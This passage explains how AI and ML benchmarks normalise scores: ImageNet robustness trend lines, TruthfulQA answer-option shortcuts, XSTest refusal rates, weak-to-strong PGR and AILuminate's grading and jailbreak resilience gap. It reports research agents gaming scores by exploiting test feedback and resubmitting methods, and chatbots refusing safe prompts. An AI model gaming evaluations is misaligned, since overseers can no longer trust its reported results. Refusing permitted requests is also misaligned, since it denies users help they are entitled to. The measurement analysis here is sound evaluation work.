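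The labellers' high starting scores don't fully explain why they lost less accuracy than the models. One labeller scored 95.7% on the old pictures and 94.8% on the new ones, while a model trained on a billion Instagram pictures fell from 95.5% to 89.6%. The sample is small, though, and all five labellers co-wrote the study. Three of them had also seen the test pictures while preparing the list of valid labels, although they then took a six-month break. The two who had not seen them did equally well on both sets.

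The findings are compatible because difficulty depends on who or what is classifying the pictures. The Mechanical Turk workers scanned 48 pictures at a time and missed more of the new ones. Trained people who studied each picture did not lose accuracy on the new ones, but the models did. Engstrom and colleagues explain how the harder pictures got into the test, and the results from trained people show that those pictures can be classified without a loss of accuracy. Most of the 11.7-point difference between scores on the two tests came from a change in the mix of pictures, which the test-makers had tried to prevent and could not see in their own data.

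### Measuring distance from the trend

The ImageNetV2 results also supplied the missing estimate of how far a model of a given accuracy should fall, since the old score predicts the new one so closely. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, turned that prediction into a measure. They tested 204 models under 213 conditions. Of these models, 78 were standard ones, trained on the usual ImageNet data with no special steps to make them robust. For each shifted test, the researchers fitted a trend line to the standard models, which predicts accuracy on the shifted test from accuracy on the standard test. A model's effective robustness is the difference between its result and the line:

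effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − accuracy that the trend line predicts

A standard model should score about zero, whether it is weak or strong. A positive score means the model does better than expected from its standard accuracy. The same idea applies to safety scores if general capability replaces standard accuracy.

The line is straight only after a change of scale. Taori and colleagues convert each accuracy x into its logit, ln(x / (1 − x)), the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2 and 99% becomes 4.6. Like the bell-curve scale above, the logit scale stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. It also keeps every predicted accuracy between 0% and 100%, whereas the raw ImageNet line of Recht and colleagues predicts a negative accuracy on the new test for any model that scores below 18% on the old one.

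Two models are enough for a rough version of the line. AlexNet's accuracies of 56.5% on ImageNet and 44.0% on ImageNetV2 have logits of 0.262 and −0.241. The best model in the ImageNetV2 study scored 82.9% and 72.2%, with logits of 1.578 and 0.954. The line through these two points is:

predicted logit = 0.908 × standard logit − 0.479

NoisyStudent, a large network from Google, scored 88.3% on ImageNet, which is a logit of 2.02. The line predicts a logit of 0.908 × 2.02 − 0.479 = 1.355, or an accuracy of 79.5%. Taori and colleagues, using all 78 standard models, predicted 79.7%. The network actually scored 80.8%, which is 1.1 points above that prediction, so its effective robustness is 1.1 points.

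A method can raise effective robustness and still be useless if it lowers accuracy on both tests but lowers the standard score more. Taori and colleagues therefore propose also measuring relative robustness, which is a model's accuracy on the shifted test with the method minus its accuracy without it. Adversarial training, which trains a model on images altered to fool it, shows why both measures are needed. On a test that takes each model's worst result among neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models were on average 6.7 points above the line. But ResNet-50 networks with this training scored 8.5 points lower on that test than the ordinary ResNet-50.

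### Which methods rose above the line

On ImageNetV2, standard accuracy accounted for practically all the variation between the standard models, and very little else changed a model's effective robustness. New network designs raised standard and ImageNetV2 accuracy together, as did training on a larger share of the usual ImageNet data. Cutting the training set to between a half and a thirty-second of its size lowered accuracy but did not change effective robustness.

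Most of the 86 models that used a specific robustness method were also near the line. One version of ResNet-50 was trained on pictures heavily altered with DeepAugment and AugMix. It averaged 58.3% on a large set of corruptions, compared with 41.6% for the ordinary ResNet-50, but on ImageNetV2 it was only 0.7 points closer to the line (0.1 points below it, compared with 0.8). Across the non-standard models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with average accuracy on corruptions and −0.05 with resistance to adversarial attacks. Better scores on ImageNet-C are therefore weak evidence of robustness to natural changes in photographs.

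The main exception was training on much larger and more varied collections of images. Among the more accurate models, the furthest above the line were a network trained on 11,000 classes instead of 1,000, at 2.1 points, and networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures, at about 1.5. This kind of training did not always help, since a network trained on 300 million Google pictures was 0.2 points below the line. None of these models came close to removing the drop. NoisyStudent, for example, still lost 7.5 points.

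Whether a method counts as robust also depends on the shifted test, so a claim of robustness means little unless it names the test. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. On that test, a model trained with DeepAugment and AugMix was 11.2 points above the line, and some models trained on extra data were up to 29.1 points above it.

On one shifted test, ImageNet-A, accuracy did not rise in a straight line with accuracy on ImageNet. The test contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while for more accurate networks, each extra point on ImageNet brought at least eight on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues point to a similar case in language. The questions in Swag, a test of common sense, were filtered in the same way, and the best model scored 59% when the test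 was published. Two months later a new model, BERT, scored 86%, one point above a human expert. A test filtered against an existing model is hard for that model and weaker models like it, so the first different model can seem to make a sudden leap. Many safety tests include prompts chosen because a current model failed on them, so they carry the same risk.

### Choosing the standard test

Effective robustness assumes an agreed standard test. That was reasonable while almost all classifiers were trained on ImageNet, but it became doubtful with CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021. CLIP models learn from pictures and their captions, and can classify images without training on ImageNet. Several studies found that they were far above the trend line.

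In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed that such a result can depend on the choice of standard test. They compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned pictures, and used ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. With ImageNet as the standard test, the YFCC models generally did better than their scores predicted. When the researchers instead used a standard test made from YFCC pictures, the ImageNet models did better than predicted.

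A model tends to score lower on a standard test that doesn't resemble its training data. The trend line then predicts a low score on the shifted test too, which the model easily exceeds. This raises the effective robustness of models trained on YFCC when ImageNet is the standard test, and of models trained on ImageNet when YFCC is the standard test.

Shi and colleagues propose predicting the shifted score from both standard tests at once. If x and y are a model's accuracies on the two standard tests, the prediction is:

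predicted logit = w₁ × logit(x) + w₂ × logit(y) + b

The weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b come from a fit to many models, including some trained on mixtures of the two collections. The prediction is now a plane in three dimensions rather than a line in two, and a model's effective robustness is how far it lies above or below the plane.

In one experiment, Shi and colleagues used 148 models trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet or both, with another rebuilt version of CIFAR-10 as the shifted test. With CIFAR-10 as the only standard test, the ImageNet models were on average 3.91 points above the line. Adding ImageNet as a second standard test reduced their average advantage to 0.56 points. The typical prediction error fell by more than half, from 2.22 points to 0.95, whereas an extra predictor nearly always improves a fit a little. They report that the advantage of CLIP models also shrinks under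 the new measure.

This doesn't lower CLIP's accuracy on shifted pictures, but it changes the explanation. A model trained on a broader range of pictures does about as well on shifted ones as its results on that broader range suggest, so no special robustness is needed to explain its accuracy. The same objection may apply to the one clear success that Taori and colleagues found, since the models above their line had trained on extra data and ImageNet was the standard test for all of them.

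The revised measure requires a standard test that matches each model's training data. Shi and colleagues had to create theirs by automatically matching captions to class names, which leaves some labels wrong. Each additional collection also requires training more models to fit the plane. The method is hard to apply to commercial models whose developers do not disclose the training data.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

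Researchers still use these tests. *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (2025), for example, uses ImageNetV2, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A to check whether a method for spotting a model's errors keeps working on shifted pictures. The old pattern also appears in *ConceptScope* (2025), which sorts a test's pictures by how common their setting was in the training data. Among 34 models, those with higher accuracy on common settings also tended to do better on rare ones.

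*CNS-Bench* (2025) uses changes that grow gradually, such as thickening snow or a photograph turning into a cartoon, but still summarises each model with an average relative corruption error. Larger models were more robust, partly because they had higher standard accuracy. Higher accuracy did not always mean greater robustness, however. For example, ConvNeXt had higher standard accuracy than DeiT3 but was less robust.

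Outside image classification, *ControlledShifts* (2026) tests programs that forecast the paths of moving objects and gives each program two scores. The first compares the program with a naive forecaster that sees neither the map nor the other objects nearby. The second compares it with a copy of itself trained without the shift. A program that forecasts poorly in all conditions can do well on the second score, because its performance has little room to fall, but it will do poorly on the first.

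"Effective robustness" no longer has a single meaning. In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026), it means accuracy on the shifted test divided by accuracy on the standard test. The paper notes that when models differ in standard accuracy, this ratio can rank them differently from the older definition, which uses distance to a trend line, and it recomputes its results with that definition.

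The two definitions give different results on ImageNetV2. VGG-19 with batch normalisation, an older network, fell from 74.2% on the original test set to 61.9% on ImageNetV2, keeping 83% of its accuracy. NASNet-A-Large fell from 82.5% to 72.2%, keeping 88%. By share of accuracy kept, the newer network looks clearly more robust. By distance from the trend line, the two are only 0.3 points apart, because the line predicts a smaller proportional loss for any network with higher standard accuracy.

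## TruthfulQA and weak-to-strong training: gains over a simple baseline

Fitting a trend line takes results from many systems. With only a few, researchers can place a score between two reference points instead. One is a baseline, which a trivial or old method would reach, and the other is a ceiling, which stands for the best result possible:

normalised score = (score − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

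A system that matches the baseline gets 0, one that does worse gets a negative number, and one that reaches the ceiling gets 1. The simplest baseline is chance. Guessing on a test with four options per question gives 25% on average, so a score of 70% becomes (70 − 25) / (100 − 25) = 0.6. With two options per question, chance is 50% and the same 70% becomes 0.4.

The formula cancels some changes in difficulty. If a revised test lowers the raw score, the baseline and the ceiling by 10 points each, or halves the distances between them, the normalised score stays the same. But it changes if the new items are harder for the system and no harder for the method that supplies the baseline. A badly chosen baseline makes the result misleading even if the test never changes.

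### Answering TruthfulQA without the questions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests whether language models repeat popular misconceptions. It has 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief, in 38 categories including health, law and finance. In the original study, humans scored 94% and the best model scored 58%. The largest models were generally the least truthful, as one would expect if models learn misconceptions from their training text.

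The main version of the test asks for free-form answers. A multiple-choice version, MC1, pairs one correct answer with four or five wrong ones. The original method compared the probabilities a model assigned to each answer, but many later users showed the model all the options and asked it to pick one. Many of the wrong options were paraphrases of each other, because the creators had written them to help grade free-form answers. Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025) that these paraphrases often reveal which answer is correct.

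They studied 256 of the questions and used two rules. One rule eliminates any option that implies another, since only one option can be correct. For example, a question about the meaning of the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" has two options that both say it is about smoking marijuana, so neither can be right. The other rule picks the odd one out, such as the only option that says nothing happens to a person who stares at their reflection in a lake.

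Neither rule requires reading the question. Turner and Kurzeja calculated that guessing among the options left by the rules would be 79.6% accurate, though they later said this figure might be slightly too high. Random guessing is 22.4% accurate. When they had Gemini 1.5 Pro apply the rules without access to the questions, its accuracy was 66.6%. For comparison, GPT-4 scored 60% at its release, and the best result they knew of in November 2024 was 80.8%. The table restates both scores relative to each of the three baselines and a ceiling of 100%.

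| | Chance (22.4%) | Rules as applied (66.6%) | Rules in theory (79.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (60%) | 0.48 | −0.20 | −0.96 |
| Best result, November 2024 (80.8%) | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.06 |

Given the negative numbers, GPT-4's score alone is no evidence that it knew the answers. The numbers don't show that GPT-4 used the rules, or that it is less truthful than a guesser. The comparison is approximate, because the published scores may cover questions outside the 256.

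The benchmark's creators replied with *New Improved Multiple Choice TruthfulQA*, which gives each question one correct and one wrong option. They chose the wrong option by hand to express the misconception and matched its format and length to the correct one where they could. They also argued that old scores were probably still valid. If models had been exploiting the extra wrong options, capable models should have scored higher with more of them, but nearly all scored higher with only two options in total.

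That argument is weaker because guessing would score about 22% on the old version but 50% on the new one, which has only two options. A model that scored 66% on the old version and 75% on the new one would have gained 9 points, but its normalised score would have fallen from 0.56 to 0.50. It could have relied on the rules in the old version and still scored higher on the new one. The creators' own checks from 2021 and 2022 are better evidence, and they suggested that models at the time made little use of such rules.

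The new version also has shortcuts. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model on the answer options for half of the questions, without ever showing it a question. It then picked the correct option for 83% of the other half. *Judging by the Cover* identifies one cue in the wording of TruthfulQA's answers: 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

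Chandak and colleagues found similar shortcuts in other tests. The last column of this table shows the score of a model that sees only the answer options, normalised with chance as the baseline.

| Test | Chance | Accuracy from the options alone | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, two options | 50% | 83% | 0.66 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 39% | 0.19 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | 10% | 41% | 0.34 |
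| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 0.46 |

MMLU-Pro revised MMLU by adding wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo, which raised the number of options from four to ten. Chance accuracy fell from 25% to 10%, but the accuracy of a model trained on the options alone rose slightly, from 39% to 41%. Correcting for chance would therefore make the new test look much harder to guess on, even though such a model does no worse on it.

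The right baseline can be far above chance, but 83% may not suit every model. A model can reach that score after training on the options, but may do much worse without that training. Before training, the same small model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. The 83% baseline makes more sense for a public test whose answers may have leaked into training data. Newer models may also need a higher baseline than older ones. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, which covers 27 models and 15 tests, found that models trained to reason at length are especially good at using the options.

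Chandak and colleagues recommend removing the answer options from multiple-choice questions. The model writes its own answer, and a second model checks whether it matches a reference answer. A lucky guess is then unlikely on most questions, so the baseline drops close to zero. On a set of mathematics questions, this method's agreement with a rule-based check was 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.26 for multiple-choice grading.

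### The model that refuses everything

A model can avoid stating falsehoods on a free-form test simply by declining to answer, so TruthfulQA's free-form version also rates how informative the answers are. Refusing works even better on a test made only of harmful requests, where a model that refuses everything scores 100%.

In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) call a model that refuses every prompt "perfectly harmless but also completely useless". Their test has 250 safe prompts worded like unsafe ones, such as a question about where to buy a can of coke, and 200 unsafe prompts. A model that always refuses scores 100% on the unsafe prompts and 0% on the safe ones, and a model that always complies gets the opposite scores.

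If we average the two rates, both of these models get 50%, which is the natural baseline for the average. With a ceiling of 100%, the formula then simplifies to:

normalised score = share of unsafe prompts refused + share of safe prompts answered − 1

GPT-4 fully answered 91.6% of the safe prompts and refused all but one of the unsafe ones, so its normalised score is 0.995 + 0.916 − 1, or about 0.91. Llama 2 with its original system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) fully answered only 40.4% of the safe prompts, so its score would have been only about 0.40 even if it had refused every unsafe prompt.

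Other ways of combining the two rates have different baselines. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) uses the F1 score, the harmonic mean of recall and precision. Recall is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and precision is the share of refused requests that are harmful. On XSTest, which has 200 harmful and 250 safe prompts, a model that always refuses has a recall of 1, a precision of 200 / 450, and an F1 score of 0.62. With 1,000 safe prompts, its F1 would be 0.29. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret without the always-refusing model's score on the same prompts.

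A test of harmful requests alone can't estimate both rates, because the two were almost uncorrelated across the 21 models in *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026).

### Performance gap recovered

In research on training methods, the baseline is often another model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, were interested in how people could supervise AI systems whose work is too difficult for them to check. They studied a version of the problem that researchers can test today, with a weak model in place of the human supervisor. The experiment has three steps:

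1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels (fine-tuning is further training on a particular task). Its accuracy is the weak performance.
2. Use the small model to label new examples, mistakes included, and fine-tune a large model on those labels. The large model is the student, and its accuracy is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. Fine-tune the same large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling.

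The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the baseline-to-ceiling formula applied to these three results:

PGR = (weak-to-strong performance − weak performance) / (strong ceiling − weak performance)

A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct labels.

Suppose that researchers run the experiment in two successive years, with newer models the second time:

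| | Weak teacher | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 60% | 72% | 80% | 12 / 20 = 0.6 |
| Year two | 75% | 80% | 85% | 5 / 10 = 0.5 |

The student's score rose by 8 points, but PGR, the share of the gap between teacher and ceiling that the student closes, fell. A better student was expected because the teacher had improved by 15 points and the ceiling by 5. From the raw score alone, the training method would have seemed to improve.

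PGR becomes unreliable when the gap between teacher and ceiling is small. If the teacher scores 80%, the student 81% and the ceiling 82%, PGR is 0.5, but a 1-point error in any one of these scores can change it to 0 or 1. With a gap of 20 points, a 1-point error in the student's score would move PGR by only 0.05. Errors of this size are common, since a test of 1,600 items has a standard error of about 1 point for a model that scores 80%. PGR becomes harder to measure as teachers and ceilings both approach 100%, so it doesn't solve the problem of saturation.

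### Results by type of task

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. They tested the models on 22 language tasks, chess puzzles, and reward modelling, in which a model predicts which of several chatbot responses people will prefer.

| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning on weak labels | When the student is larger |
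|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest teachers, up to more than 0.4 when the gap is small | PGR falls |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Little improvement |

Of these tasks, reward modelling is the closest to how developers train chatbots, and it had the worst results. On the language tasks, the researchers got much better results by adding a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the teacher. For the weakest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. For smaller students, the added term did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning.

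PGR can also change simply because the gap between teacher and student has changed. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) used AlexNet as the teacher in an image task and found that PGR fell steadily as this gap widened. Comparisons between years are therefore clearer if researchers report all three underlying scores and not just the ratio.

The weak teacher may also be too low a baseline. Burns and colleagues considered whether their PGRs were high because the strong model's knowledge was easy to bring out. They tested models on seven language tasks by putting five correctly labelled examples in the prompt, with no fine-tuning. For the largest models, this was competitive with fine-tuning on correct labels in many of the tasks. Where prompting works that well, a high PGR is little evidence that the weak teacher's labels were useful.

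*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) supplements PGR with the "outperforming ratio", which compares the student with a strong model trained directly on the limited supply of correct labels. If the directly trained model makes fewer errors, there is no reason to use the weak teacher, even if PGR is high.

### Automated researchers

Researchers still use PGR in its original form, for example in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025). Because it reduces a research problem to one number, it is also a convenient target for AI agents that do research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents to raise PGR on a set of chat preferences, with two small open models as teacher and student. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after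 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and received a PGR each time, so the test set guided their search as well as measuring the result. Some agents kept whichever random seed had scored best, and some worked out test answers from changes in the score. The PGR of 0.97 therefore likely overstates how well the methods would do on new data.

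Wen and colleagues also applied two of the methods to mathematics and coding problems. One worked on both, and the other worked only on mathematics. They tried another method, which had reached a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) applied the same formula directly to safety tests. The baseline is a model's score before the new training, and the ceiling is a perfect score. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure in small open models. Three to five tests measured each kind. The best methods closed 26% of the gap for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), 67% for jailbreaks, 82% for deception and 96% for reward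 hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants).

These percentages are geometric means over the tests for each failure. If a method closes 80% of the gap on one test and 20% on another, the ordinary average is 50% but the geometric mean is 40%. If it makes no progress on one test, its overall score is zero, so an agent can't get a high score by improving on only one test.

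Chen and colleagues avoided very small gaps by using only tests on which the untrained model scored between 5% and 90%. Noise is still a problem near the upper limit. The tests had about 200 items on average, so a score of 90% has a standard error of about 2 points, or a fifth of the remaining gap. The reported result is also the best of roughly 150 methods for each failure, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the maximum of many noisy scores biases it upwards. In 26 of the 39 cheating attempts that the researchers confirmed, agents tried to exploit this noise by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a higher score. The top-ranked methods still beat the untrained model for all ten failures on tests that the agents never saw, so noise can't explain all of the improvement.

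The jailbreak result has a further weakness because its tests consist of harmful requests. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. A model that refuses everything would fail those checks, but one that has started to refuse harmless questions about weapons or drugs could still pass. In separate experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that increased refusals of harmless requests.

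## AILuminate: grades relative to a reference system

A benchmark that compares chatbots from many companies needs a baseline that suits all of them. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, uses small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as its baseline. Its grades depend on how often a chatbot gives harmful responses compared with those models on the same prompts.

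### Prompts and judges

MLCommons launched the first full version in December 2024. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, describe a test made of single prompts, with no follow-up questions, in 12 hazard categories:

- Physical hazards: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.
- Non-physical hazards: non-violent crimes, defamation, hate, intellectual property and privacy.
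- Contextual hazards: sexual content, and specialised advice such as medical or legal advice without a disclaimer.

According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, each language has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 hidden ones, with 1,000 hidden prompts per hazard. Only the hidden set counts towards an official grade. Companies receive the final report but not the prompts their system failed. MLCommons balanced the two sets so that a system should score about the same on both. A system that does much better on the practice prompts has therefore probably trained on them.

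An ensemble of language models judges whether each response violates AILuminate's written standard. MLCommons trained some of these models on responses that three people had labeled by majority vote. It keeps secret which models it uses and how it combines their verdicts, because a company could otherwise use the same ensemble to filter its chatbot's responses and get a perfect score without being perfectly safe.

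MLCommons accepts that a chatbot could earn the top grade by refusing everything, but expects such a system to be an outlier.

### How the grades work

A system's score is the percentage of its responses that violate the standard, so lower is better. Four of the five grades depend on the ratio of this score to that of the reference system:

ratio = system's violation rate / reference system's violation rate

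| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% violating responses, whatever the reference |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times the reference's violations |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times |
| Poor | More than 3 times |

MLCommons sets the reference using models with open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It takes the two with the lowest violation rates and uses the higher of their rates. If the best two models violate the standard on 3% and 4% of prompts, the reference is 4%. Both models then get at least a Good, so there are always two small, freely available models at the level MLCommons considers competitive. It sets one reference this way for the overall grade and another for each hazard.

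The English results in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* cover 15 systems. Four received a grade of Very Good, including two Claude models and Google's small open model Gemma 2 9B. Eight, including GPT-4o, were Good, two were Fair, one was Poor, and none was Excellent. Mistral Large was Fair on its own and Good with a filter on its output, so a grade applies to the complete system, not just the underlying model.

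The Excellent grade allows only 12 violating responses to 12,000 prompts. Even a perfectly safe system may not be able to earn it. If the judges wrongly flagged 1% of acceptable responses, they would count 120 violations.

### When the reference moves

Suppose a chatbot's violation rate is 1.5% and the reference rate is 4%. The ratio is 0.375, so the chatbot's grade is Very Good. If two safer small models come out and the reference rate drops to 2%, the ratio rises to 0.75 and the grade drops to Good, although the chatbot behaves as before. The table shows how the same change affects other systems.

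| System's violation rate | Grade with the reference at 4% | Grade with the reference at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | Very Good | Very Good |
| 1.5% | Very Good | Good |
| 3.5% | Good | Fair |
| 7% | Fair | Poor |

Ghosh and colleagues intend this. They expect the reference to improve over time and so raise the standard for everyone. This helps buyers judge whether a chatbot is safe by current standards, but it hides progress over the years. If chatbots and the reference all halved their violations every year, most grades would never change. ImageNet-C instead divides by AlexNet's errors, so its scores show long-term progress but not what counts as good today.

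MLCommons could separate a change in a system from a change in the reference by running the old reference models on each new version of the test. Those models have open weights, so this would be possible even years later. MLCommons also tested OLMo, an older open model with less safety training, as a control to show how difficult the test was. Including OLMo in every version would provide a fixed baseline alongside the changing reference.

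The falling reference follows from the rule, but MLCommons has not yet documented any change of reference for the English safety test. The thresholds have stayed the same since the launch, including in version 1.1, which added French. In June 2026, MLCommons still listed version 1.0 of the safety benchmark with the same grading scale.

MLCommons has also prepared for new versions by tying every official score to a particular release. Anyone who publishes a result from a retired version must call it "obsolete" and unsuitable for safety decisions. New results from a retired version may appear in scientific publications only alongside results from the latest one. This rule could help track progress, because it would produce systems with scores on both versions.

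### References for other languages and hazards

The reference can also differ between languages. In the French edition of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, Gemma 2 9B is graded only Good. The grades alone don't show whether it gave more violating responses in French than in English or the reference gave fewer.

A trial run in Chinese shows how lenient a relative grade can be. In MLCommons' *General Purpose Ai Chat Benchmark 0.5 Zh Cn Practice Ensemble*, a system could be graded Very Good on prompts about indiscriminate weapons with a violation rate of up to 29.8%. The thresholds imply that the reference system's own rate was about 60%. For defamation, the limit was 16.0% and the reference's rate was about 32%. The test was unfinished, so these rates may not be reliable, but the same rule in a finished test would still allow a high violation rate to be graded Very Good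 if the reference's rate were high enough.

The scale also loses a grade when the reference system is very weak or very strong. If the reference's violation rate exceeds 33.3%, three times that rate is more than 100%, so no system can be graded Poor. This happened for weapons in the Chinese trial. If the reference's rate falls to 0.2%, half of it is 0.1%, so any system that qualifies as Very Good also qualifies as Excellent.

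### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Ghosh and colleagues consider judging errors the largest source of error in the scores. They designed the ensemble of judges to miss as few violations as possible, so it wrongly flags many acceptable responses. They argue that these false flags affect the grades much less than the scores, because the reference system's score has the same bias.

If the judges miss a tenth of the violations from every system, the violation rates of the tested system and the reference system both fall by a tenth, so their ratio stays the same. False alarms do not cancel out, because they add a similar amount to both rates.

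Suppose a system's true violation rate is 1% and the reference's is 4%, a ratio of 0.25. If the judges catch every violation but also flag 3% of acceptable responses, the measured rates are:

system: 1 + 0.03 × 99 = 3.97%

reference: 4 + 0.03 × 96 = 6.88%

The ratio is now 0.58, and the system gets a Good instead of a Very Good. The same judges would give a bad system too high a grade. A system with a true rate of 12.8%, 3.2 times the reference, would have a measured ratio of about 2.2 and get a Fair instead of a Poor. False alarms pull every ratio towards 1, which makes systems look more alike than they are. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the margin of error around a score can span more than one grade.

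### The resilience gap

In October 2025, MLCommons released a draft benchmark for jailbreaks, version 0.5. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, took 1,200 of AILuminate's public prompts and sent them to each system unaltered. They then altered every prompt with each of a set of known jailbreak tactics and sent those versions too. One judge assessed all the responses. The resilience gap is the difference between the two results:

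resilience gap = share of non-violating responses in normal use − share under attack

They tested 39 open-weight text models, whose names they withheld. The average share of non-violating responses fell from 79.89% in normal use to 60.07% under attack. All 39 models did worse under attack. Four kept the same grade, 29 dropped one grade and six dropped two.

The result differed slightly in a smaller trial with prompts that combined text and pictures, where one of five systems did better under attack. Goel and colleagues suggest that a system may do better because it detects the attack more easily than the plain request, or because the altered prompt confuses it so much that it gives no harmful answer.

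MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* uses a different reference, a single small open-weight model. Its grade thresholds are violation rates of 7.7%, 23.1% and 46.3%, which imply that the reference model's own rate is about 15.4%. The same thresholds apply in normal use and under attack, so the average violation rate of 20.1% in normal use would be Good, and the average of 39.9% under attack would be Fair. The researchers regraded normal use with the new judge and reference, so the normal-use grades are not comparable with those from AILuminate version 1.0.

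### A larger gap can belong to a safer system

The gap measures how much an attack changes a system's behaviour, which is different from how safe the system is. Consider two systems, graded with the thresholds above:

| | Non-violating in normal use | Non-violating under attack | Resilience gap | Grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 99% | 85% | 14 points | Very Good, then Good |
| System Y | 90% | 80% | 10 points | Good, then Good |

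System X has the larger gap and drops a grade while system Y keeps its grade, even though X is safer in both conditions. A system that gave harmful responses to half of prompts both with and without attacks would have no gap. A developer could also reduce the gap by making a system less safe in normal use.

The same thing happened in the published results for different hazards. These are averages over the 39 models:

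| Hazard | Non-violating in normal use | Non-violating under attack | Resilience gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 88.90% | 63.19% | 25.71 points |
| Privacy | 85.15% | 63.81% | 21.34 points |
| Suicide and self-harm | 73.92% | 58.67% | 15.25 points |
| Sexual content | 59.28% | 52.87% | 6.41 points |

Hate had the largest gap of all 12 hazards and sexual content the smallest. The models still gave the most violating responses on sexual content in both conditions, so the small gap does not mean they were most reliable there.

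Goel and colleagues report both grades and the gap. They treat safety in normal use and resistance to attack as separate properties, since a system can be strong in one and weak in the other. The grades are directly comparable because both use the same prompts, judge, reference and thresholds. Non-specialists can use the grades to see how a system compares with current models, and a company can track the gap as a single measure of the attacks' effect. For example, a company could set a maximum gap for each hazard and delay any release that exceeds it. As the example of systems X and Y shows, this rule would also need a minimum share of non-violating responses under attack.

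AILuminate does not present its grades as a measure of risk. An attacker needs only one success, so a system with a good average can still be dangerous.

### What the size of the gap depends on

Each tactic counts equally in the score under attack, although some had a large effect on the models and one had almost none. If two tactics each lower the share of non-violating responses by 40 points, the gap between the scores with and without attack is 40 points. Adding two tactics that have no effect cuts the gap to 20. Gaps from two versions of the benchmark are therefore comparable only if both versions use the same tactics, or if the testers publish a result for each tactic so that readers can compare the shared ones.

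The judge can also change the gap. The ensemble from version 1.0 was built for a test in which most responses are acceptable, and some of its models could not handle the longest attack prompts. Goel and colleagues replaced the ensemble with a single language model and checked it on altered versions of a 921-item set with known answers. The new judge missed 17.1% of violations and wrongly flagged 29.7% of acceptable responses.

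The same judge is used in both conditions to make the results comparable, but this works only if it makes the same mistakes in both. If its false-alarm rate in normal use were 29.7%, it would have flagged at least 29.7% of responses there, but it flagged only 20.1%. It therefore probably makes more false alarms under attack, which would widen the gap between the two conditions.

The correction for judging errors that Chouldechova and colleagues describe gives a rough idea of the effect. Applied to the measured violation rate of 39.9% under attack, it gives:

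(0.399 − 0.297) / (0.829 − 0.297) = 0.19

By this estimate, only about 19% of the responses under attack were real violations. The true rate in normal use is unknown, because the measured 20.1% probably includes false alarms. The estimate is uncertain, since the judge's error rates on the 39 models may differ from those on the small test set. Still, it shows that the true gap could be far from the measured 20 points. Jailbreaks clearly can make models less safe, as the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark found, but this judge is too inaccurate to measure by how much. Goel and colleagues say that its accuracy would not be acceptable in a version 1.0.

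### After version 0.5

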